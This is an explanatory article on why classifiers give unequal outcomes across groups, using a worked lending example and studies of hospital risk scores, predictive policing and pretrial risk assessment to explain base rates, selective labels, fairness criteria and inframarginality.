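# How base rates, scarce positive examples and group size produce unequal classifier outcomes

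## Classifiers, groups and the numbers used to compare them

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using recorded facts about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to screen résumés, and hospitals use them to identify patients who need extra care. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which a program derives the rule from past cases with known outcomes. Such a rule may treat two groups of people differently even if nobody designed it to, often because of the make-up of the past cases. One group may have reached the desirable outcome less often than another, the records may include few members of that group who did reach it, or the group may have few records overall.

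These properties of the data often occur together, but they work in different ways, and a remedy for one can leave another unchanged. Calling them all "imbalance" makes these differences easy to miss. Most of the vocabulary for telling them apart comes from the textbook *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, MIT Press, 2023).

### From past records to a decision

A hypothetical lender has data on 10,000 past applicants, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. All of them received a loan, so the lender knows who repaid. Before making each loan, it knew only whether the applicant's credit record was strong or weak. In both groups, 80% of applicants with a strong record repaid, as did 20% of those with a weak one. Apart from size, the groups differ only in the share of applicants with a strong record, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

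| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record, repaid | 3,200 | 320 | 3,520 |
| Strong record, defaulted | 800 | 80 | 880 |
| Weak record, repaid | 800 | 320 | 1,120 |
| Weak record, defaulted | 3,200 | 1,280 | 4,480 |
| All | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The features, usually written X, are the facts known in advance. The outcome is Y, with Y = 1 for the positive outcome and Y = 0 for the negative one. "Positive" here means desirable, so repaying a loan is positive and defaulting is negative. *Classification*, the textbook's third chapter, warns that work on loan default often codes default as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" and causes much confusion. Medical studies that code an illness as positive also depart from the convention used here.

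A learning program uses the records to give each applicant a score, a number that often estimates the probability of the positive outcome. With a single two-valued feature, the program can calculate the score by counting. Of the 4,400 applicants with strong records, 3,520 repaid, so a strong record has a score of 80%. Of the 5,600 with weak records, 1,120 repaid, so a weak record has a score of 20%. For any number of features, the ideal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x whose outcome is positive.

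The lender turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and accepting everyone whose score lies above it. To find the threshold that produces the fewest errors, suppose a fraction p of the applicants with some given features will repay. The lender cannot tell these applicants apart, so it has to treat them alike. Accepting them all is wrong for the fraction 1 − p who default, and rejecting them all is wrong for the fraction p who would have repaid, so accepting produces fewer errors exactly when p is greater than one half. The rule that makes this comparison separately for every combination of features is called the optimal predictor, and no other rule based on those features makes fewer errors in total. In the loan example, it accepts every applicant with a strong record and rejects every applicant with a weak one.

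The threshold of one half comes from counting both kinds of error equally, and it changes when their costs differ. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default loses c units, accepting an applicant is profitable on average when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, or equivalently when p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is one half when c = 1. A case study of American credit scores in *Classification* assumes that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about 86%. At that threshold, the invented lender would reject every applicant, including those with strong records. The lender example keeps the two errors equally costly.

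Even the optimal predictor makes 2,000 errors among 10,000 applicants. It accepts 880 people who default and rejects 1,120 who would have repaid. This 20% error is noise, because the credit record is not enough to predict with certainty whether somebody will repay. More records of the same kind would not reduce it, but a more informative feature might.

Real lenders use many features, so the counting method stops working. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Most combinations will appear rarely or never in 10,000 records, so the program has to fill the gaps by generalising from similar applicants. How well it can do this for a given group depends on how many records it has to learn from. The optimal predictor is a theoretical benchmark, and trained classifiers vary in how close they get to it.

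The lender's rule does not use group membership. Adding it would change nothing, since a strong record means an 80% chance of repayment in both groups. But scores are still correlated with group: members of B make up 9% of the applicants with strong records and 29% of those with weak ones. The correlation usually gets stronger with more features. Many features that are each only weakly correlated with a person's group can together identify it with high accuracy, as *Classification* points out, so a program can reconstruct a group label that someone deleted from the data.

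### Four counts and the rates they give

A yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways. For the lender's rule, applied to all 10,000 applicants, the counts are these:

| | Accepted | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid (Y = 1) | 3,520 true positives | 1,120 false negatives | 4,640 |
| Defaulted (Y = 0) | 880 false positives | 4,480 true negatives | 5,360 |
| All | 4,400 | 5,600 | 10,000 |

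Every rate that matters for comparing groups is one of these numbers divided by another.

| Rate | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who repay | 4,640 / 10,000 = 46% |
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the classifier accepts | 4,400 / 10,000 = 44% |
| True positive rate | Share of repayers whom the classifier accepts | 3,520 / 4,640 = 76% |
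| False negative rate | Share of repayers whom the classifier rejects | 1,120 / 4,640 = 24% |
| False positive rate | Share of defaulters whom the classifier accepts | 880 / 5,360 = 16% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of accepted applicants who repay | 3,520 / 4,400 = 80% |

The base rate, which medical writers call prevalence, describes the applicants and, unlike the other five numbers, doesn't depend on the classifier. True positive rate and positive predictive value, also called recall and precision respectively, are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator. An applicant who will repay cares about the true positive rate, which is the chance that such an applicant gets the loan. The lender's accountant cares about positive predictive value, which is the share of loans made that are repaid.

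To compare two groups, one tabulates the counts and computes the rates separately for each group, which gives eight counts in total. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) builds six common fairness measures from these eight counts alone. Each measure is a rate in one group minus the same rate in the other, so zero means perfect equality. A single overall error rate can hide poor performance in one group. *Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, gives the example of a classifier with "5% error" that performs terribly for a minority. If a group supplies a fifth of the cases and the classifier makes no mistakes elsewhere, a 5% overall error rate means a 25% error rate in that group.

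### Three criteria of equal treatment

Which rates ought to be equal? Researchers have proposed dozens of answers, and *Classification* reduces them to essentially three.

Independence requires the score or decision to have the same distribution in every group. For decisions, this means equal selection rates. If a lender accepts 44% of group A, it must also accept 44% of group B, even if the groups repay at different rates. Many papers call this demographic parity.

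Separation requires the same equality, but only among people with the same outcome. Repayers in B must have the same chance of a loan as repayers in A, and defaulters in B the same chance as defaulters in A. For decisions, this means that true positive rates and false positive rates must both match across groups, a condition also known as equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires only that true positive rates match. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses equal opportunity as its measure of unfairness. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) adopts "false negative rate parity" for health care. This is equivalent to equal opportunity, because true positive and false negative rates add up to one.

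Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. A somewhat stricter version, calibration by group, also requires the score to be numerically right, so that a score of 70% goes with a positive outcome 70% of the time in each group. The lender's scores have both properties because, in the example, people with strong records repay 80% of the time in both A and B, and people with weak records repay 20% of the time. When applied to the accept-or-reject decision alone, sufficiency requires the groups to have equal positive predictive values and equal shares of would-be repayers among the people rejected.

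Each criterion matches an intuition about fairness, but the criteria are largely incompatible when base rates differ. Barocas and colleagues hold in their preface that none of them is enough to show conclusively that a system is fair. For example, a lender could satisfy independence by choosing carefully among applicants from group A and at random among those from group B.

### Base rate, positive examples and group size

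Sorting the lender's records into cells, one for each combination of group and outcome, shows all three properties.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | All | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
| Group B | 640 | 1,360 | 2,000 | 32% |
| Both | 4,640 | 5,360 | 10,000 | 46% |

Group B has the lower base rate, 32% against 50%, whether because of unequal incomes, past discrimination or how the outcomes were recorded. It supplies 20% of the records but only 640 of the 4,640 positive examples, or 14%. This share is low partly because B is small and partly because a smaller proportion of its members repay. A group's share of the positive examples equals its share of the records multiplied by its base rate and divided by the overall base rate, which for B is 0.20 × 0.32 / 0.464 = 0.138.

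This does not make the count of positive examples redundant. A share is a proportion, while a learning program works with an actual number of records, and that number can change while every proportion stays put. Some variations on the lender's data make the point:

| Version of the data | Records, A and B | Base rates, A and B | Positive examples from B | B's share of positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
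| As above | 8,000 and 2,000 | 50% and 32% | 640 | 14% |
| Equal base rates | 8,000 and 2,000 | 50% and 50% | 1,000 | 20% |
| Equal group sizes | 5,000 and 5,000 | 50% and 32% | 1,600 | 39% |
| Ten times the data | 80,000 and 20,000 | 50% and 32% | 6,400 | 14% |

Collecting ten times as much data gives the program ten times as many repayers from B to learn from, but does not change the gap in base rates. Making the groups equal in size does not change it either. If the lender lost half the files of B's repayers, the remaining records would contain 320 repayers among 1,680 people, an apparent base rate of 19%, even though B's members repay as often as before. The base rate in the training data can therefore differ from the rate among next year's applicants, and a classifier learns only from the training data.

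Recent experiments by Ma and colleagues, who use the same four cells, test "prevalence imbalance" (different base rates) and "group-size imbalance" separately. To study the first, they hold both groups at 3,000 training records and cut the positives in group B from 1,500 to 30, replacing them with negatives. To study the second, they keep each group half positive and half negative and shrink B from 3,000 records to 60, while enlarging A to keep the total at 6,000. The first design lowers both B's base rate and its number of positive examples, so it cannot by itself show which of the two causes the harm.

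The smaller group does not always have the lower base rate. Ionescu and colleagues, whose medical examples treat illness as the positive outcome, simulate six combinations of group size and base rate. In one of them, the minority makes up 20% of the 10,000 people and has a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. That minority would supply about a quarter of the positive cases, more than its share of the population.

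Class imbalance is a property of the whole dataset. Brzezinski and colleagues define it as the share of positives among all records, and separately define the group ratio as the protected group's share of all records. In the lender's data, class imbalance is 0.46 and the group ratio is 0.20. Neither figure shows whether base rates differ between groups. For example, two groups of 5,000 with base rates of 70% and 30% would have a balanced value of 0.5 on both measures.

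The pattern in the loan example is common in real data. The Adult dataset, one of the most widely used in fairness research, records whether people in a census sample earned over $50,000 a year. It covers 32,650 men and 16,192 women, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) reports that about 30% of the men but only 11% of the women are in the high-income class. These figures imply that women make up a third of the records but roughly 15% of the positive examples, close to group B's 14%. Women are about half of the adult population, so their small share of the records reflects how the dataset was put together.

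The textbook covers group size in *Introduction* and base rates most fully in *Classification*. *Introduction* describes "sample size disparity", in which a random sample contains fewer records from a minority, and many data sources under-represent minorities even further. According to the chapter, this disparity matters only if the groups differ systematically in how features relate to the outcome. If they don't, records from A are as useful as records from B for learning to predict outcomes in B. This is true of the lender's two groups, which have identical repayment rates for each kind of credit record. *Classification* deliberately sets aside the problem of limited data and examines which problems, including unequal error rates, would remain with the optimal predictor.

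## What a difference in base rates can mean

The base rate in the lender's files, meaning the share marked "repaid", is 50% for group A and 32% for group B. For these figures to equal the share of applicants in each group who would repay, the lender must have a file for every applicant and mark files by the same standard in both groups. Otherwise, the true gap may be larger or smaller than the recorded one, or may not exist.

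### Real gaps and measured gaps

A difference in base rates can reflect a real difference between groups. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large American hospital. The Black patients had 1.90 active chronic illnesses on average and the white patients 1.20, although the Black patients were almost three years younger. Average HbA1c, a blood measure of diabetes severity, was also higher among Black patients, at 6.4% compared with 5.9%. The researchers did not try to explain the gap in health, but they described barriers to care that poorer patients face even with insurance, such as transport, working hours and childcare. If a classifier treated illness as the positive outcome, the base rates for these two groups would differ because the patients' health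 differs.

The hospital's own software chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending, not their illness. It was a commercial product of a kind that, by industry estimates, covered about 200 million Americans a year. Spending was a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest. It is easy to get from insurance claims, and sicker people do cost more on average. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. As a result, most of the gap in illness did not show up in spending. Black patients had 58% more illnesses than white patients but only 12% higher costs ($8,442 against $7,540).

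The software's scores predicted patients' costs accurately but their health much less accurately. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the care programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new predictors on the same patients, changing only the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

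Arrest records can also distort in the other direction, showing a large gap where behaviour hardly differs. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups and fairly even across the city. But drug arrests were concentrated around two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

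Lum and Isaac next fed the police records into a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur. For every day of 2011, they noted which squares of the city map the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, not anyone's race.

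This was a simulation. Oakland did not use the software, and police did not typically use it for drug crimes, so the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the study "hypothetical", as The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* reports. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure it independently. Critics also objected that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. Some of that use is still away from the user's home, so the estimate must misplace it, but probably not enough to produce a 200-fold difference.

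According to The Markup (2021), a later study in Los Angeles by PredPol's founders found that people of colour were arrested at about the same rate whether the software or human analysts picked the hot spots. This doesn't show that the software was right about where crime happens. If the analysts relied on the same kind of police records, they and the software could agree closely and both be wrong.

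A recorded gap often mixes real differences with differences in measurement. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (Russell, 2020) collects figures on young people who return to the American justice system, which such studies code as the positive outcome. In a study of a Florida risk assessment, courts found that 40.4% of Black youths and 33.8% of white youths had reoffended. The corresponding base rates for a Virginia assessment were 33.0% and 19.9%. Russell attributes such gaps to structural factors, including policing, rather than to race itself. The figures alone do not show how much of each gap comes from the young people's behavior and how much from how closely police watched them.

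### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A court only finds out whether a defendant would offend before trial if it grants bail, and a bank only finds out whether an applicant would repay if it lends. Outcomes that are visible only for people who received a favourable decision are called selective labels.

The invented lender avoided this problem because all 10,000 past applicants received loans. If it had lent only to those with strong credit records, it would have files on 4,000 borrowers from A, of whom 3,200 repaid, and 400 from B, of whom 320 repaid. The recorded base rate would be 80% in both groups, and the gap of 18 percentage points would not appear in the records.

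Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, the lender can only put limits on the true base rates. In group B, 320 people certainly repay and whether another 1,600 would repay is unknown, so the base rate is between 16% and 96%. In group A it is between 40% and 90%. The ranges overlap, so either group could have the higher rate.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that wide limits can still be enough to answer some questions. They measure the accuracy of an algorithm already in use by its error rate in each group, and its unfairness by the gap in selection rates. They then ask whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the algorithm efficient, meaning that no rival could improve on one of these measures without doing worse on another. If none would, they can construct a single rival that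 is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The work is theoretical so far, and applications to real data are in preparation.

Exact answers require assumptions, usually that applicants with the same features would repay at the same rate whether or not they got a loan, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of getting one. The lender's strict rule violates the second assumption, since nobody with a weak record ever receives a loan. If the lender also lent to a random tenth of the applicants with weak records, it would see 80 repayers among 400 borrowers in A and 32 among 160 in B. Multiplying by ten gives estimates of 800 and 320 repayers with weak records. Adding the repayers with strong records gives 4,000 out of 8,000 in A and 640 out of 2,000 in B, which are the true rates of 50% and 32%. To learn this, the lender would make 560 extra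 loans, and 448 of them would default.

Selective labels also undermine fairness checks. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out that if the lender checks equal opportunity only among accepted applicants, both groups' true positive rates are 100% because everyone checked was accepted, so the gap is always zero. They prove more generally that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results overall.

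One response is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. For base rates, Valdrighi and colleagues derive the resulting distortion:

estimated gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender rejects, and e is the average prediction error among those rejected, positive if the predictions are too optimistic. The strict rule rejects 80% of B and 50% of A. If the predictions understate repayment by 5 percentage points in both groups, B's estimated base rate falls by 4 points and A's by 2.5, so the gap appears to be 19.5 points instead of 18. When rejection rates differ, predictions that are equally good for both groups can therefore still distort the estimated gap.

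Records can also be missing for reasons unrelated to any decision about the people concerned. In Boston, an app called Street Bump used the sensors in residents' phones to detect potholes and report them to the city. Barocas and colleagues cite the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that smartphone ownership was lower in poorer districts and in those with many elderly residents. Since the app reported only potholes, the records missing from those districts were positives, and the streets there could look better than they were.

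### One table, several histories

Each of these mechanisms could have produced the lender's figures for group B, which are 640 repayers and 1,360 defaulters.

| Possible history of group B | Would repay | Would default | True base rate | How the files came to show 640 and 1,360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 640 | 1,360 | 32% | Every file is present and correct |
| Biased measurement | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | The lender marked 360 repayers as defaulters because they paid late |
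| Selective labels | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% | 1,000 applicants got no loan, and 860 of them would have repaid |
| Missing positives | 1,280 | 1,360 | 48% | The lender lost half of the repayers' files |

Looking at credit records as well does not necessarily help. Suppose that 640 of the 1,280 repayers in the last row had strong records and 640 had weak ones, and that the lender lost the files of half of each kind. The surviving files would match its original data exactly, with 320 repayers of each kind, 80 defaulters with strong records and 1,280 defaulters with weak ones. But they would understate how often B's applicants repay. The repayment rate in the files would be 80% for applicants with strong records and 20% for those with weak ones, while the true rates would be 89% and 33%.

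Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, produced this kind of resemblance experimentally. They studied programs that look for unusual records, such as possible fraud, without training on known outcomes. The positive outcome here, being a genuine outlier, is undesirable. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal base rates of 5% or 10%, then deleted between 1% and 80% of the outliers in one group. All four programs they tested had a lower positive predictive value in that group, mainly because the share of the group they flagged was larger than the share that were still outliers. They then repeated the experiment with groups whose base rates actually differed, and the results were qualitatively similar. They used simulated data because nobody knows for certain which biases a real dataset contains.

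How a difference in base rates arose determines whether a repair will work. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested a theorem by Blum and Stangl about training data that has lost some of a minority's positive examples at random. The theorem assumes that the two groups' true base rates are equal and that noise is equal and limited. Under these assumptions, and given enough data, the optimal predictor for the undamaged population is among the rules that make the fewest errors on the damaged data while satisfying separation.

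This works because random deletion removes accepted and rejected positives in the same proportion, which leaves a rule's true positive rate unchanged. The false positive rate doesn't change either, since no negatives are deleted. An optimal predictor that satisfied separation before the deletion therefore still satisfies it afterwards. But ordinary training can produce a model that rejects too many people from the minority group, because so few of the group's positive examples remain.

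Akpinar and colleagues tested this on simulated people with three features each. The minority made up 20% of the population, and random noise reversed 40% of all outcomes. With 300 training records, the rule trained under separation agreed with the optimal predictor on 84% of test cases, averaged over different amounts of deletion. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 records and 98% with 30,000. At 3,000 records, ordinary training still came closer to the optimal predictor when 20% or less of the minority's positives were missing.

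The researchers then made the true base rates differ. Before they added noise, the optimal predictor accepted 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority. After they deleted 40% of the minority's positives, the rule trained under separation agreed with the optimal predictor on only 42% of minority test cases, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Of 100 people in the majority, the optimal predictor accepts 80 and rejects 20. Noise reverses 40% of the outcomes, which leaves 48 positives among those accepted and creates 8 among those rejected, so the true positive rate is 48/56, or 86%. In the minority, the same calculation gives 30/50, or 60%. The optimal predictor therefore violates separation, and a program required to satisfy separation cannot select it. A lender that imposes separation to make up for lost files must already know that the true base rates are equal, which it cannot learn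 from the files.

### Evidence from outside the table

Barocas and colleagues call a fairness criterion observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of features, group, score and outcome, meaning how often each combination occurs. Independence, separation and sufficiency are all observational. If two histories produce the same joint distribution, any quantity calculated from it is the same for both. More records of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the distribution, but they don't help determine which history produced it.

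In the textbook's hiring example, an employer uses performance ratings to train a program that screens applicants, and one group of employees has lower ratings. Managers may have rated the group unfairly, an unwelcoming workplace may have held its members back, or the difference may go back to the schools they attended. The ratings are compatible with any of these explanations or a mixture of them. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out more generally in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions to choose between them.

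The kind of evidence needed depends on the suspected cause. If the concern is a proxy, a separate measurement of the same thing can help, as the drug survey did for Oakland and the laboratory tests did for the hospital. Such measurements also have flaws. For example, some people conceal drug use in surveys, although Lum and Isaac argue that they have much more reason to hide it from the police. If the concern is missing files, the lender could compare its records with an independent count, such as the payments that reached its bank account.

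Dealing with selective labels requires decisions that are at least partly random. The lender's experiment with a tenth of its weak applicants is one example. Courts sometimes provide another unintentionally, because they assign bail judges almost at random and some judges are stricter than others. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so more outcomes can be observed.

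Experiments can also show why a gap exists. Kusner and Loftus suggest showing doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with a particular ethnicity. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. This suggests that part of the spending gap comes from the relationship between patients and doctors, though the trial does not show how much.

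### Base rates that change after training

Even a perfectly recorded base rate describes the past. Populations change, which machine learning researchers call drift, and if one group changes more than another, a classifier that isn't retrained can start to produce unequal outcomes for the two groups.

How much harm this does depends on what has changed. Suppose group B's true base rate rises from 32% to 44%. This could be because 40% of its applicants now have strong records, up from 20%, while applicants with each kind of record repay at the same rate as before. The lender's scores of 80% and 20% are then still correct. The base rate would also rise to 44% if the mix of records stayed the same but 35% of B's applicants with weak records now repaid, up from 20%. The score for those applicants would then be 15 percentage points too low. If the lender had stopped lending to people with weak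 records, it would not notice the error.

Decisions based on a classifier can cause drift in the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols find extra crime. Each day they added 20% to the crimes observed in the squares the algorithm had targeted, and they used the increased counts for later predictions. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city. In the HRDAG answers, Lum adds that this feedback loop can start even with unbiased data, because the algorithm would make representative records unrepresentative. Barocas and colleagues describe a later proposal that avoided the loop in simulations by updating the model only when an observed crime was surprising given the model's predictions.

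Decisions can also change the outcomes a classifier is supposed to predict. Studies that use the near-random assignment of bail judges have found that detention before trial makes a conviction more likely. If a court detained people because of a high risk score and then checked the score against their convictions, the score would look more accurate than it was. In lending, rejected applicants lose a chance to build a strong credit record, so a gap between groups that began as a recording error could become real.

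Valdrighi and colleagues include this effect in their model, where a decision changes an applicant's later features and, through them, the chance of repayment. Their algorithm therefore takes later rounds of decisions into account as well as the current one. It predicts the outcomes of rejected people, allows for the likely error in those predictions, and encourages accepting some applicants in order to improve them. In simulations based partly on real data, its fairness and performance were comparable to those of a version given every true outcome.

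## Why accurate predictions err differently when base rates differ

Suppose the lender's files are complete, correct and numerous enough to show every repayment rate exactly. Its scores of 80% for a strong credit record and 20% for a weak one are then right for both groups, and its rule is the optimal predictor. The lender still turns away half of the people in group B who would have repaid, compared with a fifth of those in group A.

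### One rule, two sets of error rates

The rates follow from the counts in the lender's files. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that turn out to be right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (3,200 + 3,200) / 8,000 = 80% | (320 + 1,280) / 2,000 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 3,200 / 4,000 = 80% | 320 / 400 = 80% |
| Selection rate | 4,000 / 8,000 = 50% | 400 / 2,000 = 20% |
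| True positive rate | 3,200 / 4,000 = 80% | 320 / 640 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 800 / 4,000 = 20% | 80 / 1,360 = 5.9% |

Repayers with strong records get loans in both groups, but fewer of B's repayers have strong records. In B, 400 applicants have strong records and 1,600 have weak ones. Four-fifths of those with strong records would repay, as would one-fifth of those with weak records, which is 320 people in each case. Half of B's repayers therefore have weak records, and the lender rejects them.

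The lender's predictions are equally accurate for both groups, but the kinds of error differ. In group A, the lender refuses 800 good loans and makes 800 bad ones. In group B, it refuses 320 good loans and makes 80 bad ones, so four out of five errors there are refusals of applicants who should have received a loan.

If s is the share of a group with strong records, its base rate is 0.2 + 0.6s, and the two error measures are:

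true positive rate = 0.8s / (0.2 + 0.6s)

false positive rate = 0.2s / (0.8 − 0.6s)

As the share of applicants with strong records (s) rises, the lender accepts a larger share of both repayers and defaulters. In a group where 80% of applicants had strong records, the lender would accept 94% of repayers and 50% of defaulters, again with 80% accuracy.

### When a lower base rate means lower scores

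If scores are correct, a group's average score equals its base rate. In group B, 20% of applicants score 80% and 80% score 20%, so the average score and the base rate are both 32%. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that groups with different base rates must therefore have different score distributions, whatever features the scores use. Better features spread the scores towards 0% and 100% but leave the average unchanged. The gap in error rates is only certain to disappear if the features predict every outcome correctly, because then there are no errors.

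A lower average usually means that more of the group falls below a common threshold, including more of the people who would have repaid. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give a condition under which the group with the lower base rate can't have the higher selection rate at any threshold. The condition is that the share of people at each score who belong to group B only falls, or only rises, as the score goes up. This is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio property. The lender's applicants satisfy it, because members of B make up 29% of those with the low score and 9% of those with the high one.

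The same holds for true and false positive rates. In both groups, the number of repayers with score r is r times the number of applicants with that score. The factor r cancels in the ratio of B's repayers to A's, so this ratio changes with the score just as the ratio of B's applicants to A's does. For defaulters, the factor is 1 − r, which also cancels.

Roughly, the condition holds when outcomes are about equally hard to predict in both groups. Gaebler and Goel tested it on data about online loans, bar exams, reoffending and police searches, comparing Black and Hispanic people with white people. It held approximately in every case, though their scores were estimates and they had repayment data only for people who had received loans.

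The difference in error rates between groups can reverse direction when one group's scores are spread out differently. The versions of group B below differ only in the information the scores are based on. In each version, 640 of the 2,000 applicants repay, every score is correct, and the threshold is 50%.

| Scores in group B | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
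| 400 people at 80%, 1,600 at 20% (as before) | 20% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 600 people at 95%, 1,400 at 5% | 30% | 89% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 people at 55%, 1,000 at 9% | 50% | 86% | 33% |
| All 2,000 people at 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group A, for comparison | 50% | 80% | 20% |

In the second version, the lender knows more about B's applicants and identifies a larger share of the repayers than in A. In the third version, it knows less, and 27% of its decisions about B are wrong. Yet both rates are higher than in A, because half of B's applicants now score just above the threshold. When the lender has no information to tell B's applicants apart, it rejects them all.

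A low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has good information. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the positive outcome was rearrest for a violent offence. The recorded base rate was 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. The scores were about equally informative for both groups, since a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested scored higher than a randomly chosen one who was not about 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. At a detention threshold of 25%, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. The researchers then made the scores for Black defendants less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates did not become equal until the 76% had dropped to 57%, when chance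 alone would give 50%. By then, the Black defendants selected for detention were no longer the riskiest ones.

### Inframarginality

Economists faced the same problem when they tested human decisions for discrimination. Gary Becker proposed comparing how often decisions succeed for each group. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally well-qualified minority applicants. But repayment rates can differ without discrimination if the groups' risks are distributed differently, as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains.

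Suppose the lender divides strong records into excellent ones, with a 90% chance of repayment, and good ones, with a 70% chance. If half of A's strong records are excellent and half are good, 80% of its borrowers repay. If a quarter of B's are excellent and the rest are good, 75% of its borrowers repay. The lender would appear too generous to B under Becker's test, even though it accepts everyone above 50% in both groups. The example also shows that correct scores can produce different positive predictive values when more than one score lies above the threshold.

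A lender's standard is evident from how it treats applicants at the margin, whose scores are close to the threshold. Positive predictive values and error rates also average over other people, most of whom may be far from the margin. These averages can therefore differ between groups even when everyone faced the same standard, a problem called inframarginality.

The averages can still provide evidence of a double standard when combined. Gaebler and Goel prove that, under their condition on scores, a group that gets fewer loans and also repays them more often must face a higher threshold. They applied the idea to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. People generally do not want to be searched, so in this case a lower threshold is the sign of unfair treatment. It shows up as more searches that find contraband less often. This pattern suggested discrimination against Black people in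 33 of 56 police agencies. The success rate of searches alone would have suggested discrimination against white people relative to Black people in about a third of the agencies.

Even a small difference in base rates can accompany a large difference in error rates. In an expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimate diabetes risk for about 15,000 American adults from age, body mass index and race. The base rate of diabetes is 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among white Americans. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would select 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it would select 79% and 67%, which are the false positive rates. The gap between these rates is six times the gap in base rates, even though the same risk threshold applies to everyone.

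Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that this conflict is typical. When scores vary continuously, the best single threshold gives unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates for "almost every" set of score distributions. In the technical sense used here, exceptions exist but are as rare as a randomly thrown dart landing exactly on a given line. The theorem rules out exact equality but doesn't show how large the gaps will be.

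They conclude that unequal error rates reflect the distribution of risk more than the quality of decisions. This holds only if the scores measure the right thing equally well in both groups. The hospital software also had one cut-off for everyone, but it was based on predicted spending, so how ill patients had to be to reach it differed between groups.

### Why ordinary training tends towards calibration

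So far the scores have been correct by assumption. Ordinary training often comes close to this without anyone asking for fairness, because a miscalibrated score makes avoidable errors. Suppose a program gives the score s to a set of people of whom a fraction p repay. Its average squared error for them is:

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The first term on the right is noise, and the second disappears when s = p. If the program scores some members of B at 70% and only 60% of them repay, lowering their score to 60% would cut its average error for them by 0.01, provided it can tell them apart from members of A with the same score.

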